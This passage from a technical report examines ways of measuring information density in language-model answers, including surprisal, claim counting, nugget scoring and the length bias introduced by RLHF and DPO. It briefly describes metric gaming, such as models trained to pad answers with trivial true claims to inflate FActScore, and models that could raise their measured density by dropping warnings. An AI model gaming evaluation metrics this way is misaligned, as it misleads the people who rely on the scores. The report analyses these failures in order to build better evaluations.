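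The share of content words is a weak test for padding, because filler also contains content words, such as "great", "question", "important", "note", "hope" and "helps". If we count numbers as content, content words make up 7 of the 15 words (47 percent) in the complete leap-year answer and about 20 of 45 (44 percent) in the padded one. A novelty measure might lower the padded answer's score if the same phrases appeared in many other answers, but it would also lower the score of a useful fact that the writer had to repeat.

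Eisenstein and colleagues used lexical density to study cooperation. In their games, two copies of a model each see information that the other can't, and must solve a task by exchanging messages with a limited number of tokens. Lexical density didn't correlate with success, although we might expect the models with the densest messages to do best under such a limit.

In one of the games, each player sees a chessboard from the same match, and together they must work out whose position came earlier. Captured pieces never return, so the players can usually tell by comparing how many pieces are left. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of the five models to do this. The others tended to list the positions of seemingly random pieces. Such a list is full of content words but nearly useless for the task, while "I have 27 pieces" would probably be enough.

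Eisenstein and colleagues also compared the models with people who had played a similar game, in which one player describes a picture and the other finds it among several. The human dialogues had an average lexical density of about 25, while the models' averages ranged from 40 to 70 (apparently the formula's result multiplied by 100). But people succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the time, more often than any of the models, and a pair used only about 60 words per game.

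The two groups didn't play under the same conditions. People had more pictures to choose from but always had a matching one, and they had a time limit instead of a token limit. They were also speaking, and 89 percent of their dialogues included words such as "okay" and "um", which lower the density. The comparison shows that people can communicate efficiently at low density, but not that low density helps. Words like "okay" may be useful, since players can use them to signal that a description was clear.

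*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on a benchmark called *OrderProbe*. Models receive the scrambled characters of a four-character Chinese, Japanese or Korean expression and must restore the order and explain the meaning. The researchers score the explanations for information density, with a penalty for length. When prompted to reason step by step, 11 of the 12 models restored more expressions, but the density scores of eight fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 30 to 42 percent correct while its density fell from 0.54 to 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on both measures, from 20 to 62 percent and from 0.44 to 0.69.

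The prompt also required an extra line of reasoning, which may explain much of the fall in density. Without it, models with higher density scores tended to restore more expressions. But Kang and colleagues designed the score to reward informative explanations as well as short ones, so this relationship may reflect the quality of the explanations more than their brevity.

### Keywords per hundred words

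A ratio can be called density and still measure only length. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five models 68 questions in English or Norwegian and requested answers in one language or the other. They used a program to extract keywords from each answer and calculated

keyword density = keywords / words × 100

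The program extracted at most 30 keywords per answer, and all but the shortest answers came close to that limit. With 30 keywords, a 200-word answer has a density of 15 keywords per 100 words, and a 400-word answer has a density of 7.5. The longer answer's density would be 7.5 whether it contained twice as many facts as the shorter one or simply repeated it.

Because the numerator was almost constant, density depended almost entirely on length. The rank correlation between the two was about −1, so sorting the answers from densest to least dense gave almost the same order as sorting them from shortest to longest. A study that found denser answers to be more accurate by this measure would therefore have shown only that shorter answers were more accurate.

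Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers not to treat density as an independent sign of quality. In their data, answers to English questions averaged 428 words with a density of 9.7 when written in English, and 204 words with a density of 20.2 when written in Norwegian. This doubling in density overstates the gain in efficiency because Norwegian joins words that English keeps apart, and tokenizers split its words into more pieces. The Norwegian answers were 52 percent shorter in words but only 25 percent shorter in tokens. If every answer contained 30 keywords, density would rise by about 110 percent per word but only 34 percent per token.

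Some of the answers were also incomplete. The researchers limited most models to 1,000 tokens, and 110 answers ended without final punctuation, about 70 percent of them in Norwegian. Cutting an answer off mid-sentence raises its keyword density if enough text remains to supply 30 keywords.

The English and Norwegian answers had similar meanings, according to a model that compares texts as numerical vectors. But two texts on the same subject can score as similar even if one leaves out several facts, so this test can't show that the shorter answers were equally informative. Other density measures, which divide a count by text length, can fail in the same way whenever the count varies much less than the length. Researchers who count claims should therefore check how closely their results follow length alone.

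### Surprisal

*Surprisal* doesn't require anyone to decide which words are important. It measures how unexpected a token is to a language model that has read the preceding text:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. A text's total surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Researchers can divide this total by the number of tokens and use the average as a measure of density.

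This average can detect repetition. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens of 3 bits each, for a total of 30 bits, and the answer then repeats it word for word. The model may give each repeated token a probability of 0.95, which is a surprisal of 0.07 bits, so the second copy adds less than 1 bit. The average falls from 3 bits per token to about 1.5. Stock phrases such as "I hope this helps!" also have low surprisal, because they are common in training data.

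Yashwante and Yu (2026), in *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, define a text's "information density" as its total surprisal, without dividing by length, so it usually rises as a text gets longer. They trained models to match series of numbers with charts and written captions. The models matched poorly when the captions were condensed to a few phrases, and improved as the captions became more detailed. But raising the average total surprisal of the training captions from 417 to 870 hardly changed the results.

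According to the theory of *uniform information density*, people tend to convey information at a steady rate, because a sudden burst is hard to process and a long predictable stretch wastes time. Four words with surprisals of 3, 3, 3 and 3 bits carry the same total information as four words with 1, 1, 1 and 9 bits, but the theory predicts that speakers will prefer something closer to the first pattern. Speakers can smooth out a burst by adding an optional word, such as the "that" in "I know that she left", so the listener can tell that a clause is coming.

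In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) tested whether good reasoning by a model follows the same pattern. They split the reasoning of Qwen3-8B into steps and measured each step's entropy, which is the average surprisal expected from the model's probabilities before a token is picked. From several attempts at the same maths problem, they selected the one whose entropy varied most or least between steps. On the AIME 2025 competition, the attempts that varied most were correct 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for those that varied least.

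So the more successful reasoning was less uniform, the opposite of what the theory suggests. The evidence is thin, though. AIME has 30 problems and Gwak and colleagues averaged three runs, so the difference is about seven answers out of 90. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the gap was smaller, at 45.6 against 43.3 percent. The test also covers only reasoning tokens from one small model, and they don't show that uneven visible answers are better.

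### Why false and random text scores high

Surprisal depends on how predictable a text is, and a true statement is often more predictable than a false one. Suppose a model has read "The capital of France is" and assigns these made-up probabilities to the next word:

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| Lyon | 0.001 | 10 bits |
| Xylophone | 0.000001 | 20 bits |

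The correct answer has the lowest surprisal, the wrong answer has about 66 times as much, and the nonsensical one has twice as much again. Ranking the three answers by information density in this sense would put them in exactly the wrong order.

Random text has even higher surprisal over a whole passage. If a tokenizer has 65,536 possible tokens and a program picks each one at random with equal probability, no model can predict the next token correctly more than one time in 65,536 on average. The average surprisal is at least log₂(65,536) = 16 bits per token, compared with 3 bits for ordinary prose in which the next token typically has a probability of 1/8. The random passage would count as more than five times as dense, although a reader would learn nothing from it.

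Checking for uniformity doesn't solve the problem. If the model correctly assigns equal probability to all 65,536 tokens, every token in the random passage has a surprisal of exactly 16 bits, so the passage is uniform.

Evaluators could first discard answers that are false or make no sense, and compare surprisal only among the rest. But surprisal would still measure how unexpected the text is to the language model, not to the reader. A model trained on thousands of explanations of leap years can easily predict the rule that years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The person who asked may never have heard of that rule, so the most useful part of the answer could have a lower surprisal than an unusual joke in the introduction.

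## Counting claims per token

Surprisal can rate a wrong answer above a right one because it measures how unexpected the words are, not whether they are true. Counting claims could avoid this. A *claim* is a single statement, extracted from a text, that someone can check as true or false. If an evaluator counts only claims that pass the check and divides by length, false and random text should score close to zero:

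claims per 100 tokens = 100 × (true, relevant and distinct claims) / tokens

A text has no fixed number of claims, and changing the counting procedure can double the number of claims per token. A figure such as "8 claims per 100 tokens" therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know how the evaluator counted. An evaluator who applies the same procedure to every model can still usually tell much denser answers from much less dense ones.

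### Nuggets with a length allowance

The US standards agency NIST, which runs a series of tests of search technology called TREC, needed a way to score answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 such questions and eight competing systems. For each question, an assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that an answer either contains or doesn't, and marked some of them as vital. The assessor then looked for each nugget in each answer and counted it only once, even if the answer repeated it.

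Voorhees also wanted to know how much of each answer was off the list. That requires a count of every fact in the answer, and assessors in a trial found the task unworkable. One answer about the actor Christopher Reeve included the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". It could hold one fact or five. So Voorhees replaced the count with an allowance of 100 characters, excluding spaces, for each nugget found:

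recall = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets on the list

allowance = 100 × all nuggets found

precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance, otherwise allowance / length

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The pilot set β to 5, which makes recall five times as important as precision. Non-vital nuggets don't count toward recall but extend the allowance, so an answer neither gains nor loses by including them.

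The Reeve answer contained two of the three vital nuggets and one non-vital nugget, which gave it a recall of 2/3 and an allowance of 300 characters. At about 170 characters, it was within the allowance, so its precision was 1 and its F score was 0.68. Padding it to 600 characters would halve the precision but lower F only to 0.66. With β at 1, the same padding would lower F from 0.80 to 0.57. In the pilot, the top system averaged 936 characters per answer, and a system that averaged 165 came fourth. When Voorhees gave precision more weight, the system with the shorter answers came first.

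Two assessors judged every question separately, each with their own list of nuggets. The ranking of the eight systems was more reliable than the scores. The assessors gave the winning system average scores of 0.69 and 0.76, but ranked the systems in the same order except for two with almost equal scores.

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the method with software called AutoNuggetizer. They used it on a 2024 TREC task in which systems search a large collection of web pages and write an answer from what they find. GPT-4o reads the relevant passages and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets of 1 to 12 words each. It then labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the software keeps at most 20. GPT-4o also decides whether each answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

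This version has no length term. The task limited answers to 400 words, but a 150-word answer and a 400-word answer with the same nuggets get the same score. To measure density, an evaluator would have to divide the score by the number of tokens.

The automatic lists had about 18 nuggets per question and the human lists about 14. Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting system rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. On the main score, tau between the automatic and human rankings was 0.89 when assessors edited GPT-4o's draft lists and 0.73 when they wrote their own. On single questions, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54 across the comparisons. The automatic method can therefore rank systems over dozens of questions, but it is unreliable for judging which of two answers to one question is better.

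Some of the disagreement comes from matching nuggets to answers. Using the same edited lists of about 14 nuggets, assessors marked 36 percent of nuggets as fully supported, while GPT-4o marked 27 percent. That is about 5.0 nuggets per answer for the assessors and 3.8 for GPT-4o, so the same texts would be nearly a third denser by the assessors' count.

A nugget list keeps irrelevant claims from raising the density, which solves one problem from the first section of this report. The leap-year question has two nuggets, one for each rule, so a sentence about Pope Gregory XIII adds length but no nuggets, and it lowers the density however finely a reader divides it into claims. But every question needs its own list, and assessors took about two and a half hours to write one by hand.

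### From sentences to claims

Newer methods use a language model to extract every claim from the answer itself, a task Voorhees' assessors found unworkable. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) breaks biographies into "atomic facts" and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of topics and checks claims with Google searches. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that a search could verify. Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), also skips sentences whose meaning it can't settle from the context. Any of these methods could supply the claim count needed to calculate claims per token, though none was designed to report that measure.

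Suppose someone asks why years ending in 00 have their own leap-year rule and gets this answer:

> Julius Caesar's calendar, which took effect in 45 BC, added a leap day every four years. This made the average year about 11 minutes too long, so by the 1500s the spring equinox fell about ten days early. In 1582 Pope Gregory XIII removed ten days and dropped the leap day from century years not divisible by 400.

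Suppose also that a tokenizer splits the text into 80 tokens. The evaluator first divides the text into passages, usually single sentences. The second sentence begins with "This", which can't be understood without the sentence before it. FActScore gives the extractor one sentence at a time, while VeriScore adds the neighbouring sentences as context.

The extractor then lists the claims in each passage, and here the count depends on how finely it divides them. These are two reasonable results:

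| Sentence | Coarse extractor | Fine extractor |
|---|---|---|
| First | Caesar's calendar, in effect from 45 BC, added a leap day every four years | Caesar's calendar took effect in 45 BC; it added a leap day every four years |
| Second | The average year was about 11 minutes too long; by the 1500s the equinox fell about ten days early | The average year was about 11 minutes too long; by the 1500s the equinox fell early; it was about ten days early; the long year caused this |
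| Third | Gregory removed ten days in 1582; Gregory ended leap years in most century years in 1582 | Gregory removed ten days; Gregory ended leap years in most century years; Gregory made these changes in 1582 |
| Claims | 5 | 9 |
| Claims per 100 tokens | 6.3 | 11.3 |

Both lists are faithful to the text, but neither is the most fine-grained list possible. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* illustrates the problem with a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York. Splitting it into one claim per state seems natural, but an extractor could split it further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists".

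Next, each claim has to make sense on its own. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won a Nobel Prize in 1921. The extractor splits the sentence at "and", so the second claim begins with "He", which a later step replaces with Einstein's name. This produces two claims, each with a date that a finer extractor could separate.

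*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires a claim to be both indivisible and independent of its context. These requirements conflict because adding the details needed to check a claim on its own also makes it easier to divide. For example, a fact-checker given "Gregory removed ten days" needs to know that the days came from the calendar and may need the year.

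The evaluator then removes duplicates. *CREDENCE* converts claims to vectors and flags a pair as a repetition if their similarity is 0.92 or higher. A lower threshold would remove more paraphrases, but it could also merge claims that differ only in a name or a number.

Counts also depend on how a method checks truth and relevance. SAFE discards claims that don't bear on the question, while FActScore keeps them. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with a search of Wikipedia. The number of supported claims per answer still correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, but the correlation for unsupported claims was only 0.82.

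The last step is to divide the number of claims by the number of tokens in the visible answer, using the same tokenizer for all models. The evaluator must also decide whether to include refusals, because counting "I'm sorry, I don't have any information on that person" as an answer with no claims lowers a cautious model's density.

### How a change of extractor can reverse a ranking

A finer extractor can change how models rank, because it raises the claim count by a larger factor for some styles of writing than for others. Suppose models A and B answer the same question in 80 tokens each. Model A writes the calendar answer above, with its subordinate clauses, and model B writes short sentences, most of which contain one fact.

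| Model | Coarse: claims | Coarse: per 100 tokens | Fine: claims | Fine: per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6.3 | 9 | 11.3 |
| B | 7 | 8.8 | 8 | 10.0 |

B has more claims per token under the coarse extractor, but A has more under the fine one. B's sentences are already close to single claims, so the fine extractor can split few of them further.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, found reversals like this in real data. They used several methods to extract claims from the same texts, which were biographies of 500 people from each of 12 models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2, with a method from the WiCE dataset, to 43.5, with a method they based on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's theory of atomic facts. FActScore's prompt produced 32.6. With that prompt, Vicuna 13B averaged more claims than the smaller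 Vicuna 7B (45.8 to 43.9), but with the Russell-based method, Vicuna 7B averaged more (59.8 to 57.3).

These counts are per biography, but every method processed the same text, so switching methods would change claims per token by the same proportions. The Russell-based method found 1.96 to 2.28 times as many claims as the WiCE method, depending on the model. A model that led another by more than about 16 percent under one of these two methods would therefore also have led under the other. GPT-4 had the most claims under every method, and the order changed only between models with similar counts.

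The examples in the extractor's prompt seem to matter more than the instruction. Two methods with the same examples but different instructions produced almost the same number of claims, 32.6 and 32.9. The Russell-based method used the same example sentences, but Wanner and colleagues had divided them more finely by hand.

The share of claims that Wikipedia supported was much more stable than the count. It averaged 33.0 percent with both the WiCE method and the Russell-based one. Finer splitting increases true and false claims together, so it changes the percentage much less than it changes claims per token, where the number of tokens stays the same.

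### How many facts are enough

With a percentage, a model can score 100 by making one safe claim. FActScore's software therefore reduces the score of answers with fewer than ten claims, multiplying it by e^(1 − 10/claims). The score then depends on the extractor again. If every claim in the calendar answer is true, the answer scores 37 percent with the coarse extractor's five claims and 89 percent with the fine extractor's nine.

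SAFE's score, F1@K, instead sets a target number of true claims, K. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = the smaller of S/K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. K is the number of supported claims that counts as enough. Below K, each additional supported claim raises the score no matter how many tokens it takes, so the score rewards length. Above K, more supported claims can raise the score only by reducing the share of claims that are false.

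Wei and colleagues reported results for two values of K, 64 and 178, which were the median and the maximum number of facts in their models' answers. *FactAlign* used 100. VeriScore sets a separate K for each kind of request, based on the median number of claims in the answers to it. The choice can decide which model wins. Suppose model X makes 30 claims, all true, in 400 tokens, and model Y makes 60 true claims and 20 false ones in 1,600 tokens:

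| K | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 178 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

X makes 7.5 true claims per 100 tokens and Y makes 3.8, and all of X's claims are true. Yet X scores higher than Y only when K, the target number of claims, is low. If a finer extractor doubled all the counts, X would also score higher at K = 64, with 0.97 to Y's 0.86, because its 60 claims would nearly reach the target.

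A high K suits the test SAFE was built for. Following SAFE's procedure, *FactAlign* added a request for as many details and examples as possible to every prompt, so a response with 30 facts met the request less fully than one with 60. For someone who asked only for the capital of Australia, 64 facts would be a poor answer. F1@K can show that a model gives many facts with few mistakes, but it doesn't measure density.

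### Padding made of true claims

Dividing by tokens penalizes pleasantries such as "I hope this helps!", which add length but no claims. Trivial facts are harder to handle because they count as claims. "Julius Caesar was a person" is a true claim in about six tokens. Adding four sentences like it to the calendar answer would raise the coarse extractor's density from 6.3 to 8.7 claims per 100 tokens, even though the answer would be worse.

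Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that such padding also inflates FActScore. A model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. When the researchers trained models to write obvious or repetitive text, the models easily scored above 80 percent without giving any substantial information. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested a simpler trick on metrics for summaries, adding sentences with no facts, such as one asserting that the summary agreed with the document. These additions could inflate scores on most of the metrics.

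Core, the remedy from Jiang and colleagues, is a filter between extraction and fact-checking. It first discards claims that the original passage doesn't support, and it never keeps two claims if one implies the other. For example, it would keep only one of these four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins: that he was a pilot, that he was a Command Module Pilot, that he had this role on Apollo 11, and that he had it on Apollo 11 in 1969.

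To choose among the claims, Core gives each a weight and looks for the permitted set with the highest total. The weight is a form of surprisal:

weight = −log P(claim | trivial facts about the topic)

For a biography, the trivial facts might be that the subject exists, breathes and is a person. A claim that follows from them has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, and the filter can drop it. With Core, the calendar answer's four trivial sentences would add 24 tokens and no claims, so its density would fall to 4.8 instead of rising to 8.7. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, adding trivial or repeated content raised the ordinary score of corrupted biographies above that of clean ones, but did not raise the Core-adjusted score.

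Core doesn't set a standard for how finely to divide a sentence. If all claims have equal weight, it keeps the most finely divided set, because more claims give a higher total. With surprisal weights, it can keep one combined claim instead of its two parts. An evaluator who counted claims after filtering would therefore get different densities for the same text depending on the weights. Surprisal also gives unusual facts more weight than useful ones, although Jiang and colleagues let evaluators choose weights that suit their users.

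### Why counts from different studies don't compare

Research on political persuasion has produced some of the largest claim counts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to change the views of people in the UK on 707 issues. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 chatbot messages, or 0.70 per message. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (August 2026) also used GPT-4o with the same extraction prompt and counted 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message.

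Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's density figure is almost three times the one from a year earlier. They consider their newer chatbot, GPT-5.6 Terra, the most obvious explanation, but add that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The earlier figure pools 19 models, some of them very small, and eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling and appeals to moral values. The later study used one model and only the strategy that relies on facts and evidence, and it covered only 60 issues, chosen because the earlier chatbots had been persuasive on them.

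The strategy alone can account for a difference this large. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 8.5 with the same facts-and-evidence prompt. Its conversations were shorter, with about four chatbot messages compared with an average of about seven in the earlier study. But if GPT-4o's conversations were average in length, it made about 3.6 claims per message, well above GPT-5.6 Terra's 2.01, which would reverse the apparent trend.

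Neither study divided by the length of the messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, use the term "claim density" for the number of claims in a conversation, which is a measure of volume. They compared an ordinary AI persuader with one that had to write messages about as long and as slowly as a human debater's. Their figures for words, turns and claims are enough to estimate a rate:

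| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, unrestricted | 294 | 6.5 | about 37 | about 1.9 |
| AI, human length and speed | 55 | 6.4 | about 12 | about 3.4 |

By their definition, the unrestricted AI was three times as dense as the other version, but per word it was little more than half as dense. It was also more persuasive, by 4.2 percentage points. In this experiment, people responded to the total amount of information rather than the amount per word.

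Across the conditions in the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In the 2025 study, the facts-and-evidence prompt lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o's claims from 78 to 62 percent. Counting claims without checking their accuracy would therefore have overstated the gain in useful information.

### Agreement with people and between runs

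Before using GPT-4o to count claims, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared it with two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages. The correlation between the model's counts and the average human count was 0.87. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can distinguish messages with many claims from those with few, but weaker evidence that it measures claims per token accurately. A model that counted twice as many claims as people did in every message would have a correlation of 1 and still double the density. The researchers also chose messages spread evenly from 0 to 10 claims, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, while the average message overall had fewer than one.

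*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims in scientific peer reviews, scores extractors against a reference list of claims. The small model Qwen3-4B had an F1 score of 0.707, compared with 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini, mostly because it missed more claims. *Peerify* reports a precision of 0.889, which is probably Qwen's. If so, Qwen's recall was about 0.59, and it extracted about two-thirds as many claims as the reference list contains. *Peerify* still used Qwen to build the benchmark, partly because the better extractors cost more. That is reasonable for collecting claims to check, where precision matters most, but claims per token measured with Qwen would be about a third too low.

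People and models also disagree about which claims are true. In Wei and colleagues' test, SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72 percent of about 16,000 claims. The researchers reviewed a sample of 100 disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76 of them, so human labels are imperfect too.

Changing the extracting model can alter the counts even if the prompt stays the same. Wanner and colleagues ran FActScore's extraction prompt on a cheaper OpenAI model than the one Min and colleagues had used. The average counts for the 12 models correlated at 0.98 with the published ones, but StableLM's average fell from 38.0 to 30.4 claims and ChatGPT's from 37.0 to 33.0, which reversed their order. The extractor may not be the main cause, because Wanner and colleagues also included refusals in their averages. FActScore leaves refusals out, and including them lowers the average most for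 models that often refuse.

There is less evidence on repeated runs of one extractor. Wanner and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 0.7, where a language model's output varies between runs, and they report one set of averages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the temperature to 0, which removes most of this variation. Random variation affects averages much less than single answers. If a rerun typically changed the count for one answer by 20 percent, the average over 500 answers would typically change by about 1 percent. Averaging doesn't remove an extractor's consistent tendency to split sentences more finely.

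### What a claim count misses

Even a perfectly repeatable count would measure only part of what makes an answer useful. In the calendar answer, the word "so" marks the extra 11 minutes as the cause of the early equinox, and the coarse extractor loses this link. Such links are most of the value of a mathematical proof, where every extracted statement can be true even when one doesn't follow from the others.

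Claim extraction can also drop caveats. *Peerify* removes speculative statements, and Claimify's standard for good extraction excludes unverifiable information. Both choices suit fact-checking, but some of the removed text may have told the reader how far to trust the rest. Advice may also go uncounted. "Ask your doctor before combining these drugs" is an instruction, so an extractor that looks for facts may find none. A model could then raise its measured density by deleting the warning.

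A working program contains no claims unless it has comments, and adding a comment to every line would raise the count without improving the program. The count also ignores tone, so a kind reply to someone who has just lost a parent would look like padding.

Counting claims per token gives every claim the same weight, whether it states the dose of a medicine or the year a company began selling it. The vital and okay labels in TREC's method partly address this, and the weighted criteria in rubrics such as HealthBench's go further. Both also show what an answer left out, which a count based only on the answer can't do, as Wanner and colleagues acknowledge. Such a count would still rate "It is divisible by 4" highly as an answer to the leap-year question, even though that answer omits the exception for century years.

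### When the ratio is usable

Claims per token works best for answers that mainly convey facts, such as encyclopedia-style explanations, biographies and news summaries. The models should answer the same questions under the same instructions, and the evaluator should process all the answers with the same extractor, prompt, examples, fact-checking source and tokenizer. If the provider updates the extractor model, the evaluator needs to reprocess the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

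The evaluator also needs to check that the answers are complete before comparing their density. Requiring each answer to cover a short list of vital nuggets would exclude the terse leap-year answer. Among answers that pass, a higher density means that the model used fewer tokens per fact. Density doesn't measure whether those facts were worth including, and the relevance check does so only in part.

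The evaluator should then repeat the count with a second extractor that divides sentences more finely or more coarsely. If the two extractors rank two models differently, the evaluator can't tell which model's answers are denser. In Wanner and colleagues' biographies, switching extractors could erase a lead of 5 percent, but none of the switches they tested would have erased a lead of 50 percent. People should also count claims in a sample of each model's answers to check whether the extractor misses more claims in one model's style than in another's.

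Evaluations should report the number of claims, the share that are true and the number of tokens alongside the ratio, because a density of 8 true claims per 100 tokens can come from 4 true claims in 50 tokens or from 80 in 1,000.

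## How training sets the length of answers

*Preference training*, the stage in which developers adjust a language model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer, explains much of why a model's answers are as long as they are. Because raters favour longer answers, this stage can lengthen a model's answers even if no one intends it. Developers can also counteract the effect or choose a length on purpose.

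### How a slight preference becomes a large one

The classic method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers train a reward model on raters' preferences. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

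Suppose raters prefer the longer answer in 56 percent of pairs. A reward model that fails to learn what else they liked can still predict their choices better than chance by scoring longer answers higher. The language model then gets a higher score for adding text to any answer, so training lengthens its answers until the drift penalty outweighs the gain.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured each of these steps in Llama 7B, a small model of that time, using three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgments of answers to general questions, Stack has votes from a technical question site, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

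| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT raters' preference for length was the weakest of the three, yet answers to the WebGPT questions more than doubled in length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a similarly small length bias in more recent human preference data, describing the bias as consistent but modest.

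To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only about 0.02 among answers of similar length. The 2 percent figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell in the same bands. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15 percent of the gain remained among answers of similar length. Stack's 53 percent may be partly due to its answers already being close to the maximum length.

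The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers over those of the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after training with the reward model. On Stack and RLCD, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model.

The judges' own bias towards length may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The model trained on the length formula won 56 percent with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive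 text.

### Why reward models rely on length

To find out why their reward models didn't learn to give accuracy more weight than length, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the models ranked each training pair. For most pairs the confidence stayed near zero, which suggests that the models had learned little from them. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs that a model ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in pairs that it ranked confidently but incorrectly. They suggest that the models relied too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length predicted the preferred answer.

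One remedy is to balance the data, so that for every pair in which the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer there is another in which it is 20 tokens shorter. The results varied widely between datasets. On Stack, balancing removed the correlation between length and reward, and the language model's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than before training. AI judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary training 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing. That reward model had apparently learned almost nothing from the raters except their preference for length.

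Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked no better. On two of the three datasets, training with the penalty did not raise the reward at all.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. DPO still contains a reward, but an implicit one, calculated from how much more likely training has made an answer:

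implicit reward = β × log(P(answer) after training / P(answer) before training)

Training increases the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. A smaller value of the constant β lets the model move further from its starting point.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO lengthened answers much as reinforcement learning had. The preferred answers in the two training sets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. After DPO, the small model Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data.

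There are at least two possible causes. Park and colleagues link the effect to extrapolation, in which the model continues a trend beyond the examples it was trained on. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO formula is sensitive to length. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the same change per token adds up to more in a longer answer. Making every token 1 percent more likely adds about 2 to the sum for a 200-token answer but only 0.5 for a 50-token one. A version of DPO that reduces this sensitivity shortened answers by 10 to 40 percent and improved their quality.

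Park and colleagues' own remedy is to add a length term to the training objective:

loss = −log logistic(reward of preferred − reward of rejected + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

Here "reward" means the implicit reward, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. Both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so the logistic function gives 0.73 instead of 0.5, as if the model had already partly learned the preference. The weight of the pair's first update therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, about 2.7 times the weight when it is longer.

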